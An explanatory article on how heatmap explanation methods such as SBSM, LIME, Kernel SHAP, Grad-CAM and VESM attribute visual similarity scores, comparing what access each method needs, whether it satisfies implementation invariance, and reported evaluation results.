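# Architecture-dependent and architecture-agnostic explanation methods for deep visual similarity models

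## What does it mean to explain a visual similarity score?

A visual similarity model takes two images and returns a score for how alike they are. It turns each image into a vector, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and compares the two vectors. An explanation method divides the score among regions of the images, so a person can check whether a match rests on the chair or on the wallpaper behind it. Some explanation methods need only the scores that the model returns for altered images. Others use signals inside the network, so they work only on networks that have the parts that produce those signals.

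Image search is a common use. A shop computes the vectors for its whole catalogue in advance. When a customer uploads a photograph, the system computes its vector and looks up the nearest stored ones. *From Pixels to Purchase* (2026) describes a search engine for home goods that stores vectors for more than 200 million catalogue images. Product matching works similarly. *PRISM* (2025), a system for recognising goods in shopping carts, selects the 35 gallery images with the highest similarity, then examines them in a comparison that takes more computation. Re-identification is the task of finding the same person or vehicle in pictures from another camera, and face recognition is a similar task.

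A bad match does little harm in a furniture shop, but *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) notes that a wrong search result in medicine can have serious consequences. The paper adds that researchers had not agreed on the best way to explain search results.

### From two images to one number

Most of the computation happens in the backbone, a trained network such as ResNet50 or DenseNet121. Both are convolutional networks, which process the image through successive layers of small sliding filters. Each filter in the last layer produces a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern appears, and these grids together form the feature map. The usual notation is y_chw, where c is the channel (which filter) and (h, w) is the position on the grid. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, ResNet50 produces 2,048 channels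 on a 7 by 7 grid, so each position lines up with a 32 by 32 pixel patch, although its values also depend on pixels well beyond that patch.

Global average pooling, or GAP, then averages each channel over all positions:

$$\mathrm{GAP}(y)_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} y_{chw}$$

The result is one vector with 2,048 entries, which doesn't record where in the image each response occurred. A strong response in the top left corner gives the same average as an equally strong one in the bottom right. Any explanation in terms of regions has to recover the positions that averaging removes.

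The last step is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of the two vectors by their lengths:

$$d(x,y)=\frac{\sum_c \mathrm{GAP}(x)_c\,\mathrm{GAP}(y)_c}{\lVert \mathrm{GAP}(x)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{GAP}(y)\rVert}$$

Here x and y stand for the two images, represented as pixels or feature maps depending on the method. The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the vectors, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1. *UISearch* (2025) gives this insensitivity to length as the reason cosine similarity is the standard choice. But dividing by the vectors' lengths complicates explanations, because changing one region of y also changes the length of y's vector, and with it the weight of every other region.

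The head is everything between the feature map and the score, which here means the pooling and the cosine. Other models have different heads. For example, SigLIP, the network inside *PRISM*, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and combines them using something other than a plain average.

### Why classifier explanations do not transfer directly

Researchers built most image explanation methods for classifiers. A classifier has one output per class, so the question "which pixels made this a heron?" refers to a specific output. A similarity model has no class outputs. Liao, Akpudo and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning*, emphasize that it also lacks the fully connected layer that turns pooled features into class scores. Class activation mapping (CAM), one of the oldest heatmap methods, relies on that layer for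 its weights.

They also say that this rules out many other methods, including Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of the feature map by gradients, and RISE, which masks random parts of the image. That seems too strong. Both methods explain a number, and a similarity score is a number. In *Why do These Match?*, Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) ran RISE on similarity models by recording the change in similarity instead of the change in a class score, and Hamilton and colleagues made the same substitution for Grad-CAM. The missing layer is a real obstacle for CAM, but adapting the other methods is mostly a matter of choosing a new target.

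The second image is the harder problem. Plummer and colleagues point out that the features that matter depend on the pair, so swapping one image can change which parts of the other contribute to the score. A region is therefore important only relative to the image being compared. For example, a photograph of a necklace may match one of a ring because both are gold, and match one of another necklace because of its shape.

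Explaining a score by altering images also requires deciding whether to alter one image or both. Suppose two garments count as similar if both have a certain button or if neither has it. Masking the button in one photograph lowers the score, but masking it in both leaves the score high, so the button appears to matter in the first test but not in the second. Altering both images also takes more computation, because N altered versions of one and M of the other require N times M comparisons. It is simpler to hold one image fixed and alter the other.

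### Attribution, background and the value function

An attribution is a list of numbers, each giving the contribution of one part of the input to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add that these contributions are always relative to a baseline input. They reason that crediting a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, so the analyst has to define what "without it" means.

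The network takes a full grid of pixels as input, so any region cut from an image must be filled with something else. This filler is called the background. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition. Hamilton and colleagues mostly use a blurred copy of the same picture, but use an average colour for two of their methods.

The choice of background can change the explanation. In one of their examples, the query and the best search result both show a person playing the guitar. With an empty background, the heatmap mainly highlights the guitar. When the background is the second-best result, a picture of a guitar, the heatmap highlights the player instead. Both heatmaps are valid, but the first explains why the two pictures are alike, while the second explains why the best result ranked above the second-best.

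With a background in hand, one can write down the score for any partial image. Let N be the set of all parts of y. A part may be a superpixel (a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colour), a square, or a position on the feature map. For any subset S of N, the value function is

$$v(S) = d(x, \mathrm{mask}(y, S))$$

where mask(y, S) keeps the parts in S and fills the rest with background. Then v(N) is the ordinary score of the untouched pair, and v(∅) is the score of x against pure background. The difference between them is the amount that an explanation has to distribute.

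One passage in the original paper describes the mask as replacing the parts in S, but in the measurements those parts are kept. The theory also treats d as a distance, where smaller means more alike, while the experiments use cosine similarity.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 as a way to split a joint payout fairly among players. For images, the players are the parts and the payout is v. Start from pure background and add the parts one at a time, noting how much the score rises when part i goes in. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average rise. As a formula:

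$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

In an example with invented numbers, a photograph of a bird has two parts, the head and the wings. The similarity score is 0.20 for the background alone, 0.50 with only the head added, 0.30 with only the wings added, and 0.80 for the full picture. The head adds 0.30 if it goes in first and 0.50 if it goes in second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. The wings add 0.10 or 0.30, so their Shapley value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.60, the difference between the scores for the full picture and the background.

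The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these four axioms:

- *Symmetry*: two parts that make the same difference to every set they could join receive the same credit.
- *Dummy*: a part that never changes the score receives zero.
- *Linearity*: if the value function is a weighted sum of two others, the credits are the same weighted sum of the credits for those two.
- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅).

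Explanations from other formulas can violate the last axiom. Hamilton and colleagues call the size of the violation "inefficiency", which here is unrelated to speed.

The uniqueness result applies only to a given v, and the analyst must still choose the parts, the background and the image to hold fixed. Two analysts can satisfy all four axioms and still produce different heatmaps for the same pair if one blurs the missing regions and the other paints them grey. Exact calculation is also impractical for most images because 50 superpixels have more than 10^15 subsets, so practical methods estimate the result from a sample of subsets.

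### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input value changes slightly. It is cheap to compute, but it can mislead where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient method gives the input no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to move in a straight line from the background b to the input y and add up the gradients along the way:

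$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (y_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(b + \alpha(y-b))}{\partial y_i}\,d\alpha$$

For a similarity model, F(y) is d(x, y) with x held fixed. The attributions sum to F(y) − F(b), a property called completeness, which is the same as the efficiency axiom.

Integrated gradients correspond to the Aumann–Shapley value, a counterpart of the Shapley value for quantities that grow continuously. The two agree on linear functions but can differ on others. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3, and the background is zero. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later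 work found counterexamples to Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that the method is uniquely determined. They provide other sets of axioms that do determine it uniquely.

### First-order and second-order explanations

A first-order explanation gives one number to each part of one image, usually shown as a heatmap. It doesn't show which parts of the two images correspond. Hamilton and colleagues give the example of two photographs of people playing with dogs, in different arrangements. A heatmap can highlight the people and the dogs in one photograph without showing that the dog there matches the dog in the other.

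A second-order explanation fills that gap with a table. Each row is a part of one image, each column is a part of the other, and each entry says how much that pair of parts contributes jointly. For two feature maps of 7 by 7 the table has 49 rows and 49 columns, or 2,401 entries. The value function now masks both images:

$$v_2(S) = d(\mathrm{mask}(x,S), \mathrm{mask}(y,S))$$

where S can contain parts of either one. To fill in the table, Hamilton and colleagues use the Shapley–Taylor index, which extends the Shapley value from single parts to groups such as pairs. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) builds a similar table for models that compare two texts. Its entries sum exactly to the similarity score, provided that the background inputs score zero against everything.

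Some researchers hold that only the table adequately explains a similarity score. Every term in a dot product multiplies a number from one input by a number from the other, so no feature contributes alone. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) makes this argument for models that match pictures with captions, and *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey of text models, concludes that first-order methods are insufficient.

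Whether that is right depends on what the user wants to know. Once x is fixed, d(x, y) is a function of one image, so it makes sense to ask which regions of y contribute to the score. That is enough for a user checking whether a product search relied on the background, but a user who wants to know which parts of the two images matched each other needs the table.

### The 2022 comparison

In a 2022 ICLR paper, Hamilton and colleagues compare nine explanation methods. Their main tests use four backbones: DenseNet121, ResNet50 and VGG11, which were trained on ImageNet with human labels, and MoCo v2, which has the ResNet50 architecture but was trained on ImageNet without labels. Four of the methods need only similarity scores for altered images, so they are architecture-agnostic (the paper's term is "model agnostic"). The other five, including Grad-CAM, are labeled "architecture dependent".

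## When does an explanation method depend on the architecture?

The 2022 comparison labels methods "model agnostic" or "architecture dependent" according to the access to the network they require. A method can also depend on the architecture by giving different explanations for two networks that compute the same function, or by requiring its user to choose a new layer or mask for each model. A method can be independent of the architecture in one of these three ways and dependent in another.

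### Access: what the method needs from the network

Plummer and colleagues divide methods into "black box" ones, which only measure how the score changes when the input changes, and "white box" ones, which read gradients or the activations of particular layers. That division is too coarse here, because white-box methods differ a lot in what they read. Roughly in order of increasing demands, a method may need:

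- *Scores only.* The user submits altered images and records the scores. This works even on a hosted search service whose network outsiders can't open.
- *A feature map and the head.* The user takes the feature map, alters it, and runs the rest of the network from there. The network must have a grid whose positions correspond to places in the image.
- *Gradients.* The score must be differentiable with respect to the pixels or the feature map, and the user must be able to run that calculation.
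- *A particular pooling layer.* CAM requires a final GAP layer, so, as *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) points out, it doesn't apply to every network. Grad-CAM removes this restriction and can target any layer.
- *A propagation rule for every type of layer.* Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes credit back one layer at a time, using a formula that depends on the kind of layer.

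In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) introduced BiLRP, which extends LRP to similarity scores. They derived one rule for linear layers followed by a ReLU, a unit that turns negative numbers into zero, and another for layers such as max pooling. A layer that fits neither rule needs a new derivation. Their proof that the credits add up to the score also assumes a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that most layers add to their output).

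The requirements on the list aren't strictly cumulative. Integrated gradients on pixels need gradients but no feature map, while a method that masks feature-map positions needs the map but no gradients.

One system can also combine several kinds of access. SANE, a method by Plummer and colleagues, pairs a heatmap with an attribute such as "golden". They describe it as a black-box method that can explain any network architecture from changes in the score, which is true of the heatmap when one of their black-box generators produces it. To decide which attributes make good explanations, however, SANE fits linear classifiers to the model's image vectors and takes derivatives there, so it also needs those vectors, which a service that returns only scores would not supply.

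### Output: would an equivalent network get the same explanation?

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however differently the networks are built. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires a method to give such networks identical attributions. One argument for the axiom is that the definition of attribution does not refer to the wiring between input and output. Another, more practical argument is that training may end at either of two sets of weights that produce the same function, and it would be odd for the explanation to depend on which. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that without the axiom, attributions may carry information about the architecture.

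Input gradients satisfy the axiom. Computing them requires access to the network's internals, but a derivative is a property of the function, so the chain rule gives the same result however the intermediate steps are arranged. Integrated gradients satisfy the axiom for the same reason. A method can therefore require access to a network's internals and still produce explanations that don't depend on them.

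LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, violate the axiom. They replace derivatives with ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. Sundararajan and colleagues show the effect with two small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. With the background at (0, 0) and the input at (3, 1), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credit the first input with 1.5 and the second with −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same credits for f, but 2 and −1 for g. DeepLIFT's credits differ because the networks subtract the 1 at different points. In f, the last ReLU receives a change of 2 (from −1 to 1) and passes on a change of 1, so DeepLIFT halves the credits. In g, the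 subtraction comes before the first ReLU, so the last ReLU passes on its full change and DeepLIFT leaves the credits unscaled.

Methods that read a feature map can break the axiom in a simpler way. Suppose a similarity model uses GAP, and we insert a layer before it that flips the last feature map from left to right. Averaging ignores position, so the score of every pair stays the same. But a heatmap read from the flipped map highlights the left of the image when the evidence is on the right. This happens to Grad-CAM and to every other method in the comparison's "architecture dependent" group. Nobody would build such a network on purpose, but it shows that these methods all assume each position on the grid stands for the matching patch of the image, which we can't confirm from the scores alone.

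The answer changes if we treat the feature map as the input. Grad-CAM, IG SAM and Kernel SAM depend only on the function that the head computes from that map, so two heads with different architectures but the same function get the same heatmap. The only remaining architectural dependence is on the backbone.

Methods that only query the model give the same explanation for two networks that compute the same function, because the networks return equal scores for the same masked images. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that this holds for LIME, which fits a simple model to the scores of altered inputs, but they object that LIME takes a lot of computation on images and may assign no importance to a feature that matters. To count as equivalent, the networks must agree on the masked images too. If they agree on every natural photograph but differ on half-blurred ones, a masking method can explain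 them differently.

The axiom doesn't apply to a comparison of ResNet50 with DenseNet121, because the two networks compute different functions and two different heatmaps may both be right. A method can also satisfy the axiom and still be inaccurate. Eberle and colleagues wrote a similarity function by hand, so they knew the correct explanation, and trained a neural network to copy it exactly. They reasoned that exact copies should get the same explanation, which is implementation invariance, though they don't use the term. BiLRP has a parameter, γ, that gives extra weight to positive connections. At γ = 0 it reduces to a formula based on the second derivatives of the score, which satisfies the axiom. Eberle and colleagues report better explanations with γ above zero, where the result depends on individual weights. They argue that gradients in deep networks become noisier with every added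 layer, and invariance doesn't prevent this noise. The test was artificial, but it is a reason not to rank methods by whether they satisfy the axiom.

### Settings: what the user must choose for each model

Grad-CAM requires the user to choose a layer, usually the last convolutional one, and the heatmap takes on that layer's resolution, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains. In ResNet50, the last convolutional layer gives a heatmap of only 7 by 7. Earlier layers give finer heatmaps but worse explanations. *Grad-CAM* (2016), the paper that introduced the method, applied it to a range of layers in AlexNet and VGG-16 and found that localisation of a "tiger cat" became progressively worse towards the shallower layers.

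Using the last convolutional layer doesn't mean using an equivalent layer in every convolutional network. In a DenseNet, each layer's output is joined to the outputs of the layers before it, so the last convolution supplies only a small part of what reaches the pooling step. *CASE* (2025), a study of heatmaps for classifiers, found unusually sparse activation in the last convolution of DenseNet-201. The heatmaps from that layer still differed clearly between classes, but the paper concludes that the choice of layer significantly affects explanation quality within a single architecture, and that users should treat it as a design decision instead of a convention.

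Methods that only query the model don't require choosing a layer, but they have other settings. Hamilton and colleagues cut images into 50 superpixels for LIME and Kernel SHAP. For SBSM, which masks one square at a time, they moved a 20-pixel window 3 pixels per step. Only LIME and SBSM used an average colour as the background.

The choice of mask can change which method scores better. In *Towards Explainable Visual Vessel Recognition Using Fine-Grained Classification and Image Retrieval*, Karus, Schwenker and colleagues tested explanations of a system that retrieves pictures of ships. They measured how far the similarity falls as they delete the pixels a heatmap ranks highest, with a lower score meaning a better heatmap. On their military ship dataset, SBSM scored 0.361 with a sliding window and 0.326 with random masks, while Sim-CAM, a method based on activations, scored 0.344. On a second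 dataset, SBSM scored 0.445 with a sliding window and 0.334 with random masks, and Sim-CAM scored 0.423. SBSM was therefore worse than Sim-CAM with a sliding window and better with random masks. However, the spread across images was wide, from 0.04 to 0.13, and SBSM scored better with either mask on a companion test that adds pixels back. Karus and colleagues had also tuned their mask parameters on a single image of one ship.

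Choosing a mask still differs from choosing a layer. A 20-pixel window runs unchanged on any network that accepts the image, even if another size would work better. A layer from ResNet50 has no exact counterpart in DenseNet121, so a user who switches between them has to choose a new layer before the method can run.

Integrated gradients on pixels need a background and a number of steps for approximating the integral, but no mask or layer. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the background, so if the sum is too far off, the user adds steps.

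### The nine methods by what they require

The table lists the nine methods of the 2022 comparison, starting with the four "model agnostic" ones.

| Method | What it needs from the model | What the user has to set |
|---|---|---|
| SBSM | Scores | Window size, step, background |
| Partition SHAP | Scores | Hierarchy of squares, background |
| LIME | Scores | Superpixels, background |
| Kernel SHAP | Scores | Superpixels, background |
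| Kernel SAM | Feature map, and scores from the head for altered feature maps | Layer, background |
| SAM | Feature map of one image and pooled vector of the other; exact only for GAP followed by a dot product | Layer, background |
| Grad-CAM | Feature map and gradients of the score | Layer |
| IG SAM | Feature map and gradients at many points between background and image | Layer, background, number of steps |
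| VESM | Feature map, gradients, image vectors, and whether the images belong to the same class | Layer |

The methods in the "architecture dependent" group all need a spatial feature map but otherwise have little in common. Kernel SAM, for example, masks positions on the feature map, sends the result through the head and records the score, without computing a gradient. It treats the head as a black box, so in that respect it is closer to Kernel SHAP than to Grad-CAM, and it would work with a head that isn't differentiable.

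SAM doesn't need gradients either, but it makes the strongest assumption about the head. Hamilton and colleagues derive its formula for GAP followed by a plain dot product. Their experiments use cosine similarity instead, so the formula is inexact even for the models they test. IG SAM and Kernel SAM are meant for heads that the formula doesn't fit exactly.

Integrated gradients on pixels, which Hamilton and colleagues illustrate but do not include among the nine, also fits neither label well. It needs gradients, so it isn't agnostic in their sense, but it doesn't depend on any particular layer.

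### Does VESM work for "any kind of CNN-based similarity architecture"?

In *Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models*, Zheng, Karanam and colleagues (2020) argue that VESM can be applied to any similarity model based on a convolutional neural network. VESM gives each dimension of the image vectors a weight, takes the weighted sum as a new score, and then proceeds as Grad-CAM does. They argue that the method is general because every such model produces image vectors, which are all that is needed to compute the weights.

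This is mostly right as a claim about access. Any convolutional network has feature maps and gradients, so anyone with access to the network's internals can run the method. VESM also requires knowing whether the two images belong to the same class, because the weights for a matching pair differ from those for a non-matching pair. In a search over unlabelled photographs, the user would have to decide whether each pair matches.

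The claim does not extend to output. For example, two images of the same class might have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.8. VESM weights each dimension by one minus the absolute difference, which gives (0.8, 0.4). Rotating the whole embedding can turn these vectors into (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) without changing the cosine of any pair. The weights then become (0.4, 0.8), which is (0.88, 0.16) in the original coordinates. The second original coordinate has half the weight of the first in the original model, but less than a fifth in the rotated one. VESM can therefore produce different heatmaps for two models that return identical search results for every query.

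There is little evidence on whether the method's settings carry over between architectures. The user chooses which layer the method uses, which *Learning Similarity Attention* (Zheng, Karanam and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, describes as "one of the intermediate layers". The "architectures" in the experiments are Siamese, triplet and quadruplet models, which differ in whether training compares images in twos, threes or fours. The base network was a pretrained ResNet50. The 2020 paper varies the data, for example by applying a model trained on cars to photographs of birds, but that leaves open whether one choice of layer would work equally well on a DenseNet or a VGG.

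## How do methods that only query the model work?

A query-only method hides part of an image, records the new score, repeats this many times, and then turns the scores into a map. The methods differ in which parts they hide together and in how they calculate each part's credit from the scores. In the invented bird example, which is small enough to work through by hand, the scores were 0.20 for the background, 0.50 with the head, 0.30 with the wings and 0.80 for the full picture.

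### SBSM: sliding a square

Dong, Collins and Hoogs (2019), in *Explainability for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, introduced Similarity Based Saliency Maps (SBSM) for image search. The procedure is:

1. Measure the distance D between the query's vector and the retrieved image's vector.
2. Set a small square of the retrieved image to zero and measure the new distance D′.
3. Give the square the importance max(D′ − D, 0).
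4. Move the square a few pixels and repeat until the whole image has had its turn.
5. Give each pixel the average importance of all the squares that covered it.

Suppose three squares cover a pixel. Hiding them changes the distance by 0.10, 0.05 and −0.03. The maximum in step 3 replaces the last change with zero, so the pixel gets 0.05. SBSM therefore can't show evidence against a match. The Shapley-based maps of Hamilton and colleagues can, because a region that lowers the similarity gets a negative value. In one of their examples, the negative regions include a chain-link fence that appears in only one of the two pictures.

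Dong and colleagues used 20-pixel squares moved 4 pixels at a time, and ran the method on vectors from ResNet50 and VGG19. Hamilton and colleagues print the formula with a minimum instead of the maximum, but they write that important regions get positive weights, which fits the original formula.

Because SBSM hides one square at a time, it measures only what a region adds when the rest of the image is visible. In the bird picture, hiding the head lowers the score by 0.50 and hiding the wings lowers it by 0.30. These drops sum to 0.80, although the whole picture scores only 0.60 above the background. The drops can also sum to too little when two regions carry the same evidence. If a photograph of a car matches equally well with either wheel hidden, neither wheel gets much credit.

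Dong and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people search. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked search results as relevant or not, and the system re-ranked the images using their answers. The maps improved retrieval accuracy in six of twelve tasks, with only three workers per task in each condition. This weakly supports their claim that the maps make searching more efficient. They suggest that when a map missed the target object, workers rejected images that contained it. If so, a map could describe the model correctly and still make the search worse.

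### LIME: fitting a linear model to random masks

LIME hides many regions at once. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes it as sampling altered versions of an input, fitting a simple surrogate model to the results, and using the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation. For a similarity model, the user cuts the image into superpixels, fills a random selection of them with background, and records the score. After many such trials, LIME finds the coefficients β that minimise

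$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\beta_0-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Bigr)^2$$

Here S is the set of visible superpixels, and the weight π(S) is larger when the masked image is closer to the original. Each superpixel then gets a colour based on its coefficient β_i. Plummer and colleagues fitted the coefficients with Lasso, which penalises their absolute values and so sets the weakest ones to exactly zero.

For the bird, let the full picture have weight 1, each one-part picture 1/4, and the background 1/16. Without a penalty, the best fit gives the head 0.46 and the wings 0.26, with a constant β₀ of 0.072. The credits sum to 0.72 instead of 0.60 because the fit doesn't have to match any score exactly. It predicts 0.072 for the background, whose real score is 0.20, and 0.792 for the full picture, whose real score is 0.80. A Lasso penalty would also change the sum by shrinking the coefficients.

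On the Pascal VOC photographs, Hamilton and colleagues report an average inefficiency between 0.10 and 0.27 for LIME, depending on the backbone. Part of this may be because they filled LIME's hidden superpixels with an average colour but compared the sum of its coefficients with a v(∅) computed from a blurred image.

### Kernel SHAP: the same fit with an efficiency constraint

Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's regression but uses weights that make the coefficients estimates of the Shapley values:

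$$\pi(S)=\frac{|N|-1}{\binom{|N|}{|S|}\,|S|\,(|N|-|S|)}$$

The denominator is zero when S is empty and when S contains every part, so these two images have infinite weight. In practice, this means the fit must reproduce their scores exactly:

$$\beta_0=v(\emptyset), \qquad \beta_0+\sum_{i\in N}\beta_i=v(N)$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the efficiency axiom. LIME's weights are all finite, so it has no such constraint.

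For the bird, the constant is now 0.20 and the two credits must sum to 0.60. The best fit to the one-part pictures under that constraint gives the head 0.40 and the wings 0.20, which are their Shapley values.

The regression returns the exact Shapley values when it uses all subsets and estimates when it uses a sample, but the constraint holds however small the sample is. If random error gives one superpixel too much credit, the others get too little and the total stays correct. The inefficiency of 0.00 that Hamilton and colleagues report for Kernel SHAP therefore confirms that the software enforced the constraint, but doesn't measure how accurate the individual credits are.

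### Partition SHAP: splitting the image into smaller and smaller regions

Partition SHAP replaces superpixels with a hierarchy of squares. It first cuts the image into two halves and scores the image with only one half visible, then with only the other. Each half's credit is the average of how much it changes the score when added to the background and when added to the other half. The method then cuts each half again and divides its credit between the pieces in the same way, once with the other half hidden and once with it visible. When it reaches the limit on evaluations, it divides each remaining region's credit evenly among that region's pixels.

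The credits of two pieces always sum to the credit of the region they came from, so Partition SHAP also satisfies efficiency by construction. Its results can still differ from the ordinary Shapley values because the hierarchy excludes some orders. The four quarters of an image can be added in 24 orders, but Partition SHAP averages over only the 8 in which the two quarters of each half are added consecutively. It needs no prior segmentation and can explain some regions in fine detail while leaving others coarse.

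### Altering one image or both

Plummer and colleagues compared three query-only methods on image pairs: a sliding window, LIME and RISE. RISE hides random regions of an image with masks, then adds up the masks, weighting each by the model's score for the masked image. Pixels that stayed visible in high-scoring images are therefore bright in the resulting map. For each mask, their version drew an 8 by 8 grid, kept each cell with probability 0.5, and enlarged the grid to cover the image. They also included Mask in the comparison, a white-box method that learns a single mask by gradient descent.

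They tested the methods on two models, one that scores how well fashion items go together and one that places images of the same type of animal near each other. They sampled 20,000 pairs from each dataset, half of them similar. They evaluated the maps with deletion and insertion tests similar to those Karus and colleagues used for ships, changing 1% of the query image's pixels at a time. Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores for insertion.

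| Method | Images altered | Fashion: insertion | Fashion: deletion | Animals: insertion | Animals: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Query only | 57.1 | 50.6 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| LIME | Query only | 55.6 | 52.7 | 76.9 | 71.7 |
| RISE | Query only | 61.2 | 46.8 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| Mask | Query only | 56.1 | 51.8 | 72.4 | 75.9 |
| Sliding window | Both | 56.6 | 51.1 | 77.6 | 76.5 |
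| RISE | Both | 58.5 | 50.6 | 77.7 | 73.8 |
| Mask | Both | 55.6 | 52.6 | 72.9 | 76.6 |

RISE with a fixed reference image was best on three of the four measures, and LIME was best on deletion for the animals. Plummer and colleagues suggest that a superpixel can capture a whole part of an animal, so LIME removes that part at once. In fashion, the important feature may be an outline, such as the cut of a dress, which superpixels represent poorly.

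They conclude that altering only the query image generally works better. That holds for every comparison on the fashion data, but on the animal data, altering both images worked better in four of six comparisons. They used few versions of the reference image, 36 for the sliding window and 30 for RISE, because they counted one pass through the network for every combination of altered images. Noise from so few masks may explain some of the comparisons where altering both images did worse.

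A model that encodes the two images separately doesn't need a new pass for each combination of altered images. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) encode each altered input once and then compare all the resulting vectors. Their models match images with text, but the same shortcut works for two images.

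Another method, RELAX, compares an image with altered copies of itself. It hides random parts of the image and measures how similar each copy's vector is to the original's. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) used RELAX to study a system that retrieves CT scans of the liver. The method needs either the vectors or a service that scores an image against an altered copy. Because RELAX doesn't compare two different images, its map can't explain why one scan matched another.

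Plummer and colleagues also asked people to guess which of two images the model considered a better match for a third. RISE heatmaps raised accuracy from 42.0% to 53.8% on the animals but lowered it from 66.0% to 56.7% on the fashion data, even though every participant who saw the fashion heatmaps called them helpful. These differences may be due to chance, because the study had only 59 participants and each version of a question received between one and four answers.

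### Second-order explanations: fitting a quadratic model

To find which parts of two images match, Hamilton and colleagues mask both images at once and add a coefficient for every pair of parts:

$$v_2(S)\approx\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}\beta_{ij}$$

A positive β_ij means that two parts raise the score more together than their separate effects predict. The weights in the regression are

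$$\Lambda(S)=\frac{|N|-1}{\binom{|N|}{|S|}\binom{|S|}{2}(|N|-|S|)}$$

This weight is infinite when S is empty, contains one part, or contains every part. The fit must therefore be exact for the background, each part alone, and the complete pair of images. Hamilton and colleagues approximate the infinite weights with 10⁸. With these weights, the pair coefficients estimate the Shapley–Taylor indices.

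The bird example illustrates the arithmetic, though it has only one image. The head alone adds 0.30 and the wings alone add 0.10, so those are the single coefficients. Together they add 0.60, so the pair gets the remaining 0.20. Splitting that equally between the head and the wings gives back their Shapley values, 0.40 and 0.20.

If two images are divided into 50 superpixels each, there are 100 parts and 4,950 pairs of parts. Of these, 2,500 pairs join a part of one image to a part of the other, and their coefficients fill the correspondence table. The coefficients of the other 2,450 pairs describe interactions within a single image.

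The second-order version of LIME uses the same quadratic model, but weights each sample by its closeness to the original pair and adds a Lasso penalty. Second-order SBSM hides one square in each image, records the change in score, and repeats this for a sample of positions, without fitting a model. To find what matches a given pixel in the query, it takes all samples whose query square covered that pixel and averages the squares hidden in the other image, weighted by the change in score.

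An earlier method for estimating Shapley–Taylor indices samples each pair separately. Hamilton and colleagues estimate all the pairs from one set of samples, and report that this often needs about a tenth as many evaluations for the same accuracy. In their abstract, they describe the reduction as "orders of magnitude". They tested the method mainly on three-layer networks with random weights and 15 inputs, and also on random functions of 15 on-off variables. With 15 inputs there are only 32,768 subsets and 105 pairs, so the exact indices can be computed for comparison. They argue that the choice of function matters little as long as it is nonlinear and not quadratic. But these tests don't establish how large the reduction would be for a trained image model with thousands of pairs.

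### Where masking goes wrong

A network trained on photographs may respond unpredictably to an image that is mostly filler. Baniecki and colleagues point out that images become unrecognisable when too many parts are missing, so the scores are based on inputs outside the range the model was trained on. SBSM is least affected because a 20-pixel square covers less than 1% of a 224 by 224 image, though the square can still introduce a hard edge that no photograph would have.

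Kernel SHAP depends much more on heavily masked images. With 50 superpixels, the images that keep only one have about 13 times the total weight of those that keep 25. The images that lose only one have the same high weight but look almost natural. The second-order weights are not symmetric in this way. Hamilton and colleagues recommend drawing the size of S at random, in proportion to each size's total weight. With 100 parts across two images, about 47% of the samples would then keep just two parts and replace the other 98 with background.

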